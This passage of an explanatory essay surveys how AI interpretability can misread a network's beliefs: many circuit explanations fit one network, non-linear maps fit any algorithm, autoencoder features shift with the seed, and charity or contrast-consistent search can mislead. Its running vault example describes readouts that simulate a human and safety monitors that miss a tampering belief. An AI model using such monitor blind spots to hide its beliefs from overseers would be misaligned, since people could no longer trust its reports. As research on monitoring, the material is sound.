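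The circuits and their interpretations alone come to 45,543 explanations. But some of the differences between explanations are harmless. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR and found that four fit perfectly. Two of these four were:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

If A means that the first of two vault cameras shows the diamond, and B means that the second one does, the network raises an alarm when the cameras disagree. The first formula checks that at least one camera shows the diamond and that not both do. The second checks whether both cameras show it or neither does, and raises the alarm if the answer is no.

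| A | B | At least one | Not both | Neither | Both | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | true | true | false | off |
| 0 | 1 | true | true | false | false | on |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | false | false | on |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | false | true | off |

"Neither" is the opposite of "at least one", and "both" is the opposite of "not both", so the two formulas fit the same pair of hidden units with the values reversed. Méloux and colleagues count them as two algorithms, but readouts based on them give the same answer to any question about the cameras.

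Interpretations can also differ in their thresholds. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, and two of them disagree about only one unit. If the threshold for "true" is 0.777, the unit means that the cameras don't both show the diamond. If it is 0.987, the unit means that exactly one camera shows it. When neither camera shows the diamond, the activation falls between the two thresholds, so the first readout is "Not both: true" and the second is "Exactly one: false", and both are correct. The choice of threshold matters to a researcher who wants to know what the unit computes, but not to an owner who wants to know about the cameras.

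The location of a variable can matter more. In the same network, "at least one" could be matched to either of two hidden units, and both placements scored 100%. The two units agree on the test inputs. But if a faulty camera sent a signal halfway between 0 and 1, one unit might be above its threshold and the other below. The two readouts would give opposite answers, and we couldn't tell from the perfect scores which to trust.

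When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that has to compute more functions.

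Large models do many things, so these toy networks may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues couldn't enumerate the explanations of a large model, but they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

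### With a flexible enough map, every algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues paired variables with particular units, and distributed alignment search also allows rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, with such maps, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem has five assumptions:

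- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. This is input-injectivity, and it means that no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give that answer. This is output-surjectivity.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
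- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. For instance, they prove that transformers, the usual architecture for such models, almost surely satisfy input-injectivity before training, if one ignores rounding.

The proof relies very little on what the network computes. Because each input produces a different activation, an alignment map can rewrite the activations so that every new coordinate identifies the input. The input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so any coordinate is enough to work out those values. This covers ordinary runs. A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually into a combination that no ordinary run would produce. We can choose the map so that it turns each new combination into an unused activation for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Output-surjectivity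 guarantees that such an activation exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, much as a Gödelizer constructs whatever dictionary makes the expected answer true.

When several algorithms fit the same network, the choice between them can change the reported belief. Two algorithms might predict the same footage of the vault, one with a variable for whether the diamond is there and the other with a variable for whether a person watching the footage would think so. Under the theorem's assumptions, both fit the predictor perfectly. A researcher who took the second variable to represent whether the diamond is there would have built a human simulator.

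The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They used indirect object identification, a task in which a text might introduce Juana and Kristi and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses a name using one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the alignment maps were invertible neural networks.

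The maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size. These models couldn't do the task, so a perfect score can't be evidence that a model runs the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training and found that the map had to compute less as the model learned the task. A map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

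On the task with four items, linear maps fit the separate comparisons well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested that the network made the comparisons early. Non-linear maps fit almost perfectly in all three layers, so their fit didn't show where the network made the comparisons.

### Choosing which maps to allow

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too rigid for the construction in the proof. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives some support for this. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables in language models, including ones for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, and information that a linear map can extract is probably easy for later parts of the network to use. But some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols recorded each symbol's position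 in the magnitude of a vector, which no linear map can isolate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who already have reason to think the features they want are linear. They find the training results suggestive, but admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so a linear map can supply part of the algorithm too. Requiring a linear map also doesn't make the explanation unique. Pairing a variable with particular units is the simplest linear case, because it requires no rotation, so all 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found would still be allowed.

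A researcher could instead allow any map but penalize complexity, for example by preferring a simple map with 95% accuracy to a very complicated one with 100%. Researchers who train probes have argued over this trade-off for years, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute an answer that the network never computed. Some test whether a probe can also memorize arbitrary labels, and others measure how many bits it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues conclude that none of this work settled the question.

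If a map fits an untrained network as well as the trained one, the fit isn't evidence about what training produced. Testing more kinds of intervention may also help narrow down which algorithms fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical question of whether the evidence picks out a single answer. It reports a simple case in which adding interventions on single components makes the answer unique again.

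Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network contains only one explanation of its own behavior, in the computations it has learned. By their standard, an account of the network is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. This excludes accounts that only get the outputs right. But a researcher needs an alignment map to compare a value such as "the diamond is gone" with a list of numbers, so this standard also depends on the choice of map.

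### Prediction, error and control

The result that any algorithm fits any network resembles an older objection in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to program states, then almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem covers, because the map between them lets a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such implementation explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

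Suppose a child can look at two pairs of pictures, showing shapes and faces, and tell whether the pairs match, meaning that the pictures are the same in both pairs or different in both. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map that works like a lookup table doesn't support this kind of prediction. The maps in the indirect object experiments had this weakness. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low.

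Testing on new inputs should therefore eliminate many contrived maps. It is less useful for distinguishing a map that tracks the diamond from one that tracks the footage, since a good predictor presumably represents both.

Demanding perfect accuracy creates a different problem, which Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate with a network that compares pairs of items. Suppose that for one pair of different items, the network enters the state it normally enters for identical items, and so gives the wrong output. An algorithm that compares every pair correctly fits the network almost perfectly, and under it the network has mistaken the two items for identical ones. Adding an exception for that pair to the algorithm makes the fit perfect, but then the network's behaviour no longer counts as a mistake.

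If a user asks whether the network believes that the two items are the same, the answer is yes under the first account and no under the second. An interpreter who always chose the best-fitting algorithm could explain away every error in the same way and would never report a false belief. To report one, she has to prefer an algorithm that fits less well for some other reason. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two such reasons. The algorithm may be simpler, or the larger system may treat the network's output as an error and correct it.

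Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring that an explanation be unique. Physicists can describe mechanics in either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Interpretability researchers might likewise ask only that an explanation predict the network's behavior and help control it. Some networks will have more than one interpretation regardless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, and that a circuit counts as a trivial interpretation of itself.

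This works for the two XOR formulas, and for accounts that differ only in detail. It isn't enough for the vault's owner, who wants to know whether the diamond is there, not what footage the predictor will output. Two explanations could predict and control that footage equally well and still disagree about the diamond.

### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

A researcher who proposes an algorithm chooses its variables. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of features from the network's activations. Its training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the learned features were the ones the network itself uses, autoencoders trained with different seeds should find the same ones.

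In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that such features are a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features "truly used" by the model.

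In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 to see which features recur. They counted two features as the same if their directions were nearly the same. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. With ten times as much training data, the share of these unstable features leveled off at around 8%.

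Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable features made both the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations and GPT-2's predictions much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features had a much smaller effect. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

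Together, the unstable features from one seed covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they weren't simply noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 20 of the 100 features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

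A readout that uses the whole plane can report the same belief whichever axes the autoencoder has learned. But a safety monitor that tracks a single feature could miss the belief with some seeds. With one seed, the autoencoder might learn a feature for "the camera has been tampered with". With another, it might spread the same information over several features, none of them active enough to trigger an alert. This is less likely for the features most important to the model's predictions, which tend to recur. However, unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, on average, so a belief about something as rare as tampering might be more vulnerable to this problem.

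Researchers don't need human labels to check whether a feature recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Few of the features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also built autoencoders from the features that recurred most across seeds. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. A monitor built this way would depend less on the seed, but it could miss a rare belief whose feature didn't recur often enough to be included.

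## Separating beliefs from goals, and the principle of charity

An interpreter left with several translations of a system's internal states can also look at what the system does. Lewis requires that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his actions, which rules out many translations. But this requirement applies to beliefs and desires together, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

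### One act, two explanations

Suppose people carry an umbrella when the probability of rain, multiplied by the loss from getting wet, is greater than the inconvenience of carrying it. Let that inconvenience be 1. Ana thinks rain is 80% likely and puts the loss from getting wet at 2. Ben thinks rain is 20% likely, but he is wearing a suede jacket and puts the loss at 8. The expected loss is 1.6 for each of them, so both carry umbrellas. An observer who sees only the umbrellas can't tell what either of them believes about the weather.

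Making the umbrellas heavier doesn't help the observer tell Ana's beliefs from Ben's. If the burden of carrying one rises to 1.5, they both still carry it, and if it rises to 1.7, they both leave it at home. By varying the burden, the observer can measure the expected loss exactly, but can't tell which probability and loss produce it. Similarly, if a system that runs a vault pays for an extra guard, it may think a theft is likely, or it may think a theft is unlikely but would be very bad. If the owner asks whether the system expects a theft, the correct answer depends on which of these it believes.

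It can also affect what happens next. If a forecaster they both trust puts the chance of rain at 40%, Ana's expected loss falls to 0.8 and she leaves her umbrella at home. Ben's rises to 3.2 and he takes his. Economists separate preferences from beliefs partly to make predictions like this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from choices over time, and mentions a study that used one to predict what Danes would do if their government cut its high tax on new cars. Many reward functions fit the same choices, so these methods need assumptions, such as that people maximize expected reward. The standard estimator in the survey also uses a single function to describe both how a person expects her situation to change and how it really changes. It can recover her preferences partly because it assumes her beliefs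 are accurate.

### A side bet on rain

The observer could offer Ana and Ben a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If they choose by expected value, each will buy it at any price below the probability they assign to rain. By varying the price, the observer finds that Ana stops buying at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2. The observer can then divide the expected loss of 1.6 by each probability to get a loss of 2 for Ana and 8 for Ben.

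*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that chooses between two treatments. If we know the agent's utility function, we can find the point where it switches from one treatment to the other. The two expected utilities are equal there, so we can solve for the agent's estimates of the treatments' effects.

The bet works only under several assumptions. Ana and Ben have to understand the ticket, so the observer must already know how to say "if it rains" in their language. The offer must not change their minds about the weather, as it might if they suspected the seller had seen a forecast. The stakes must be small enough that twice the money is worth twice as much to them. And money must be worth the same to them whether or not it rains.

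The last assumption is the hardest to check. Cara agrees with Ben that rain is 20% likely, but money is worth 16 times as much to her on a wet day, perhaps because she would need a taxi. If she buys a ticket at price *q*, her expected gain is 0.2 × 16 × (1 − *q*) and her expected loss is 0.8 × *q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.8, so Cara bets exactly as Ana does.

| | Probability of rain | Value of money in the rain, compared with dry weather | Highest price for the ticket |
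|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | The same | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.2 | The same | 0.2 |
| Cara | 0.2 | 16 times as much | 0.8 |

More bets wouldn't necessarily expose the difference. To calculate an option's expected utility, we multiply the probability of each possible state of the world by the option's utility in that state, then add up the results. If we multiply a state's probability by some number and divide every utility in that state by the same number, the total doesn't change. We can use a different number for each state, as long as the new probabilities still add up to one. The result is an agent with different beliefs who makes all the same choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a sufficiently rational agent's preferences fix a unique set of probabilities, but the uniqueness depends on assuming that each outcome is equally valuable in every state.

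Ana and Cara share only their choices, so an interpreter who reports only what the rival readings have in common can't tell us whether either of them expects rain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson took this approach to meaning, which he identified with the structure that competing interpretations share.

### Simplicity and irrational agents

Ana, Ben and Cara all choose well given their own beliefs and goals. Real people often don't, so an interpreter also has to work out how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not be the right one.

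They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's biases and the effects of her false beliefs. The observer already knows the environment and the entire policy, so watching the person would add no information. The observer has to work out which reward function and planner produced the policy.

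Without further assumptions, every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Suppose Dana carries an umbrella exactly when the sky is dark. All of these explanations fit:

- Dana wants nothing at all, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- Dana's only goal is to carry an umbrella exactly when the sky is dark, and she acts on it.
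- Dana's only goal is to avoid behaving this way, and she always picks the option she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can get Dana's policy from any explanation that fits her by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the explanations on the list, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, so the choice of language matters here, as it did for Lewis's measure of naturalness.

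Simplicity also does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If Dana wants to stay dry and plans sensibly, her behavior equally fits someone who wants to get wet but plans so badly that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. The second description is longer by only a couple of minus signs, which reverse the goal and the planning.

The rest of the argument is less secure, because simplicity would lead the observer away from the correct explanation only if that explanation were noticeably more complex than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which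 choices are irrational. But human behavior is complicated too, and the correct explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. The point about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that she can't get these from observation alone. They infer that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. The theorems cover only behavior, but an interpreter who can see inside a network might find out whether it calculates expected losses and picks the smallest or the largest. She would need an alignment map to do this.

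### What a competent agent reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start with much stronger assumptions. The observer knows the agent's goal, because she sets it, and the agent is good at achieving goals. They prove that she can then work out how the agent's environment behaves by giving it different goals and seeing what it does. The theorem assumes that:

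- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't choose at random.
- For any goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

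The proof works much like the side bet. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a vault door jams. She tells the agent that it can succeed either by pressing a red button and then closing the door 100 times with at most 20 jams, or by pressing a blue button and then closing it 100 times with more than 20 jams. A competent agent will press the button for the more likely outcome. The observer repeats this with other numbers in place of 20. The number at which the agent switches buttons, divided by 100, is close to the probability of a jam.

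If the true probability is *P*, the estimate is off by at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). With *P* = 0.2, *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.04. An error of that size is harmless for a door that jams one time in five, but it could exceed the entire probability of an event as rare as a theft. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behavior puts no useful limits on the probabilities when an agent needs to get only the next step right.

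Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that many agents can't satisfy the assumption about competence. A suboptimal agent that chooses deterministically from its current state alone will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some long enough goal. They instead certify the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their algorithm checks its result against the true probability of the transition, so that probability must already be known. But the method of Richens and colleagues may tolerate a good deal of incompetence in practice. They trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the method still recovered the probabilities accurately when they did well on average.

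The assumption that the agent can see the state it is in also fails for the vault, since a thief can take the diamond without changing the footage. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can only partly observe and to agents that choose at random. Interpreters still have to know that the agent is pursuing the goal they gave it, and that it understands the goal as they do.

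The method recovers how the environment behaves, which may not be what the agent believes. The two match in the theorem because an agent without accurate information couldn't do so well. To recover the agent's own view, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible according to its own model of the world. The same method then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which is part of what an interpreter wants to find out.

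### Beliefs that behavior leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well we can predict what an agent will do in a new setting from its behavior in a familiar one. They assume the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the observer can see the utility the agent is maximizing. Finally, they assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the familiar setting.

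These assumptions can still leave important beliefs open. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about everything in the original setting and disagree about these new patients. The models give these recovery rates:

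| Patients | Causal model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | Either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug | Model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug | Model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives the original patients treatment B whichever model it has, so a doctor can't learn from watching it treat them which treatment it thinks is better for the new patients.

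Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a known change like this one. Ruling out actions is easier if the new circumstances were already common in the original setting, or if the agent is grounded in several settings. If the observer knows which part of the setting has changed but not how, she can't rule out any action. Even without a change, she can't determine some of the agent's beliefs. For example, Bellot and colleagues also prove that any behavior in the original setting is consistent with the agent believing that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another social group, and with it believing that the patient would have fared very differently.

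These results also depend on knowing the agent's goal. In the medical example, if the AI's goal is recovery, its behavior puts some limits on how strongly it could prefer one treatment for the new patients. The limits are looser if the AI has instead learned to pursue a stand-in for recovery that registers success in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover. If the observer doesn't know how the stand-in relates to recovery, there are no limits. As in the umbrella problem, when the goal is unknown, the behavior is compatible with almost any belief.

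### Four versions of charity

Behavior alone doesn't give an interpreter what Davidson says is needed, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (quoted by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). The factors are belief and meaning, and the principle of charity supplies the method by holding belief steady.

Davidson's principle of charity has two parts, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly reasons logically. AI researchers have since turned this requirement into a training loss for readouts. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what she herself would believe in the same situation, especially about things in plain view. Davidson held that if she can't find enough consistency in someone's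 behavior, there is nothing to interpret, so he didn't think of charity as generosity.

Other philosophers have proposed different things for a charitable interpreter to maximize.

| Version | What the interpreter should attribute | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (Davidson) | As many true beliefs as possible | Readings on which the subject is mostly wrong |
| Humanity (Richard Grandy) | What she would think in the subject's place | Beliefs the subject had no way to arrive at, even if they are true |
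| Rationality (Lewis) | Beliefs and desires that are reasonable given the subject's evidence and history | Beliefs that defy the evidence, and desires that make no sense |
| Knowledge (Timothy Williamson) | As much knowledge as possible | Readings that make beliefs true only by luck |

Grandy, who proposed the principle of humanity in 1973, imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul is looking at a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. Out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. An interpreter who only maximized truth would conclude that Paul was thinking of the man in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would attribute to Paul a mistake that anyone in his place might have made.

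Williamson's version deals with similar cases. Suppose a man looks at a stranger and guesses a dozen things about her life. They are all false of her but happen to be true of another woman, whom he has never met or heard of. If we interpreted him so that as many of his beliefs as possible were true, we would take his guesses to be about the other woman. But he couldn't know any of those things about her, so that reading adds nothing to his knowledge, and Williamson's principle gives no reason to adopt it.

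Lewis's version is close to Grandy's, since the interpreter can rely only on her own opinion of what is reasonable. The two differ if she knows that she reasons badly about some subject, such as probability. On Grandy's version she would attribute her own mistakes to others, while on Lewis's she would attribute what she ought to have thought.

The choice of which version of the principle of charity to use can change a readout's answer. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and played a recording to the camera, and the vault's system receives only the footage. The system is in the same state as whenever the footage shows a diamond. Maximizing truth favors translating that state as "the camera shows a diamond", because that is still true. Humanity favors "the diamond is in the vault", because a person watching the footage would believe that. Rationality favors the same translation as humanity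 unless the footage contains signs of tampering that people overlook, in which case the system should have concluded that the diamond was gone.

### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson used charity to argue that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. He held that what a person believes is what a fully informed interpreter would take them to believe. An interpreter has to use charity, so she will find that the speaker mostly agrees with her. This doesn't yet show that the speaker is right, because they might share errors.

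Davidson therefore imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world. She uses the same method as any other interpreter, so she finds that the speaker mostly agrees with her. Since all her beliefs are true, most of the speaker's must be true as well. *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* (Ward, 1989) quotes Davidson's conclusion that "massive error about the world is simply unintelligible". Such error would require this interpreter to find someone massively mistaken, which her method rules out.

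Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that the argument seems to need an omniscient interpreter who actually exists. If she doesn't exist, the argument shows only what she would find if she did, and it needs a further step to reach our actual beliefs. An omniscient interpreter also wouldn't need charity if there were already a fact about what the speaker believes, since she would know it. The argument works only if correct interpretation is what makes it true that someone has a belief. Davidson accepted this, but a researcher who thinks beliefs are states inside a network that exist whether or not anyone interprets them has no reason to.

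Davidson also held that our most basic beliefs are about whatever usually causes them. On that view, the states of a vault predictor trained in a simulated room are about the simulation, and most of them are true. This rules out massive error, but it doesn't show that the network is right about any real room.

### When the subject knows more than the interpreter

The interpreters who build readouts aren't omniscient, so in practice "true" means true as far as they can tell. This matters most when the system has information they lack. Suppose an interpreter studies the vault predictor over 100 days. The diamond is in the vault on 90 of them. On five days the owner openly takes it out, and on the other five a thief has it and the footage is fake. The predictor has one state that is active whenever the diamond is there and another that is active whenever the footage shows it. The interpreter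 wants to know which state to translate as "the diamond is in the vault".

| State | Days active | Days it seems right to an interpreter who trusts the footage | Days it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the diamond | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Tracks the footage | 95 | 100 | 95 |

An omniscient interpreter who maximized truth would choose the state that tracks the diamond. An interpreter who trusts the footage would choose the other state and think she was being charitable. Her readout is a human simulator, and it gives the wrong answer on the five days when the owner most needs the right one. Training a readout on her labels would also push it toward simulating a human, and researchers have measured how much readouts copy human errors.

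Switching to another version of charity doesn't solve this by itself. If she asks what she would think in the predictor's place and imagines watching the footage, she gets the same wrong answer. She could ask what the predictor ought to believe given all the details it can detect, but she may not know what those details are evidence for. Maximizing knowledge doesn't help either, because she thinks the state tracking the diamond is mistaken on those five days and so can't count it as knowledge.

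Evidence that the predictor is more reliable than she is would help. If she discovers just one of the thefts, she can look back and see which state was right that day. She can then accept that the predictor sometimes differs from her because it is more accurate. Davidson's method allows for this, since an interpreter may attribute a belief she thinks is false if what she knows about the subject makes that more reasonable. But she needs some independent way of learning what happened, which charity can't provide.

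### People who reason badly

Critics of charity point out that people make systematic mistakes, and that psychologists can describe them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An interpreter who insisted on coherence would have to conclude that people took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Some may have, but when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", a majority still made the mistake.

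Stephen Stich used results like this to argue that irrational people can still have beliefs that others can describe. He thought that interpreters look for similarity to themselves rather than rationality. We can make sense of people who get the Linda problem wrong because we are tempted to make the same mistake. On this view, if we can't interpret a creature, that may show only that it is very different from us. This would be a serious limitation for readouts, because a network could have orderly states that guide its behavior and still seem incoherent to people.

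Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett rejected strong forms of charity for similar reasons in 1983. But they thought an interpreter should call people irrational only after finding an account, supported by evidence, of what people are doing when they depart from the rules. The Linda experiment meets this condition, since people seem to judge how well each description fits Linda instead of how probable it is.

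Davidson could accept most of this. He sometimes wrote that interpreters should maximize agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this misleading. He wanted interpreters to make sense of a speaker's errors, which depends on what the interpreters know about the speaker's history, values and psychology. The less directly a belief depends on what is in plain view, the more room there is for explicable mistakes. But errors still need a background of agreement. People can be wrong about how likely Linda is to be a bank teller only if they know roughly what banks and tellers are.

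This answers the objection, but it makes charity less useful to someone who doesn't yet understand the subject. We recognize the Linda mistake because we know a lot about how people think. An interpreter can sometimes explain a network's errors too. For example, the network might misjudge the vault after dark because its training footage contained no night scenes. When she has no such explanation, applying charity leads her to change the translation until the error disappears, even if the network is mistaken.

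## Searching a network for a consistent set of truths

An interpreter who assumes that a system mostly agrees with her will misread it wherever it knows more than she does. She can apply Davidson's principle of coherence without knowing where the diamond is, because "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" can't both be true or both be false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this requirement in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a language model's activations (a weighted sum of the activation values) that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. They expected few features other than truth to behave this way.

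### Training a probe on coherence

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and doesn't need people to provide the answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the sentences people supply must include clear positive and negative cases.

The researcher runs the model on both texts and records an activation at the end of each. The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, she subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. The main remaining difference within each pair should be that one text is true and the other false.

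A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and *p*⁻ the probability for "No", the loss for the pair is:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. If it were the only term, the probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 every time. The second term measures confidence and is small only when at least one probability is close to zero.

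| Pair | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bad: undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bad: yes to both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Good pair, reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The reversed pair has the same loss as the original, so the loss doesn't show which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to find out. If two statements get opposite values, one of them is false, so the statement that both are true is false too. In their own tests, they instead used whichever labeling was more accurate, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

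Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, on topics such as the sentiment of reviews and common sense. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. They also added absurd answers to the prompts, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained above 80%. They concluded that CCS can find what a model knows even when its output is false, although they noticed that adding correct answers to the prompts had a similar effect on the models.

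Training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is, so the probe's probabilities aren't the model's degrees of belief. Suppose a model is 60% confident that the answer is yes. A probe that reported 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no would have a loss of 0.16, while one that reported 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001.

### Other features are just as consistent

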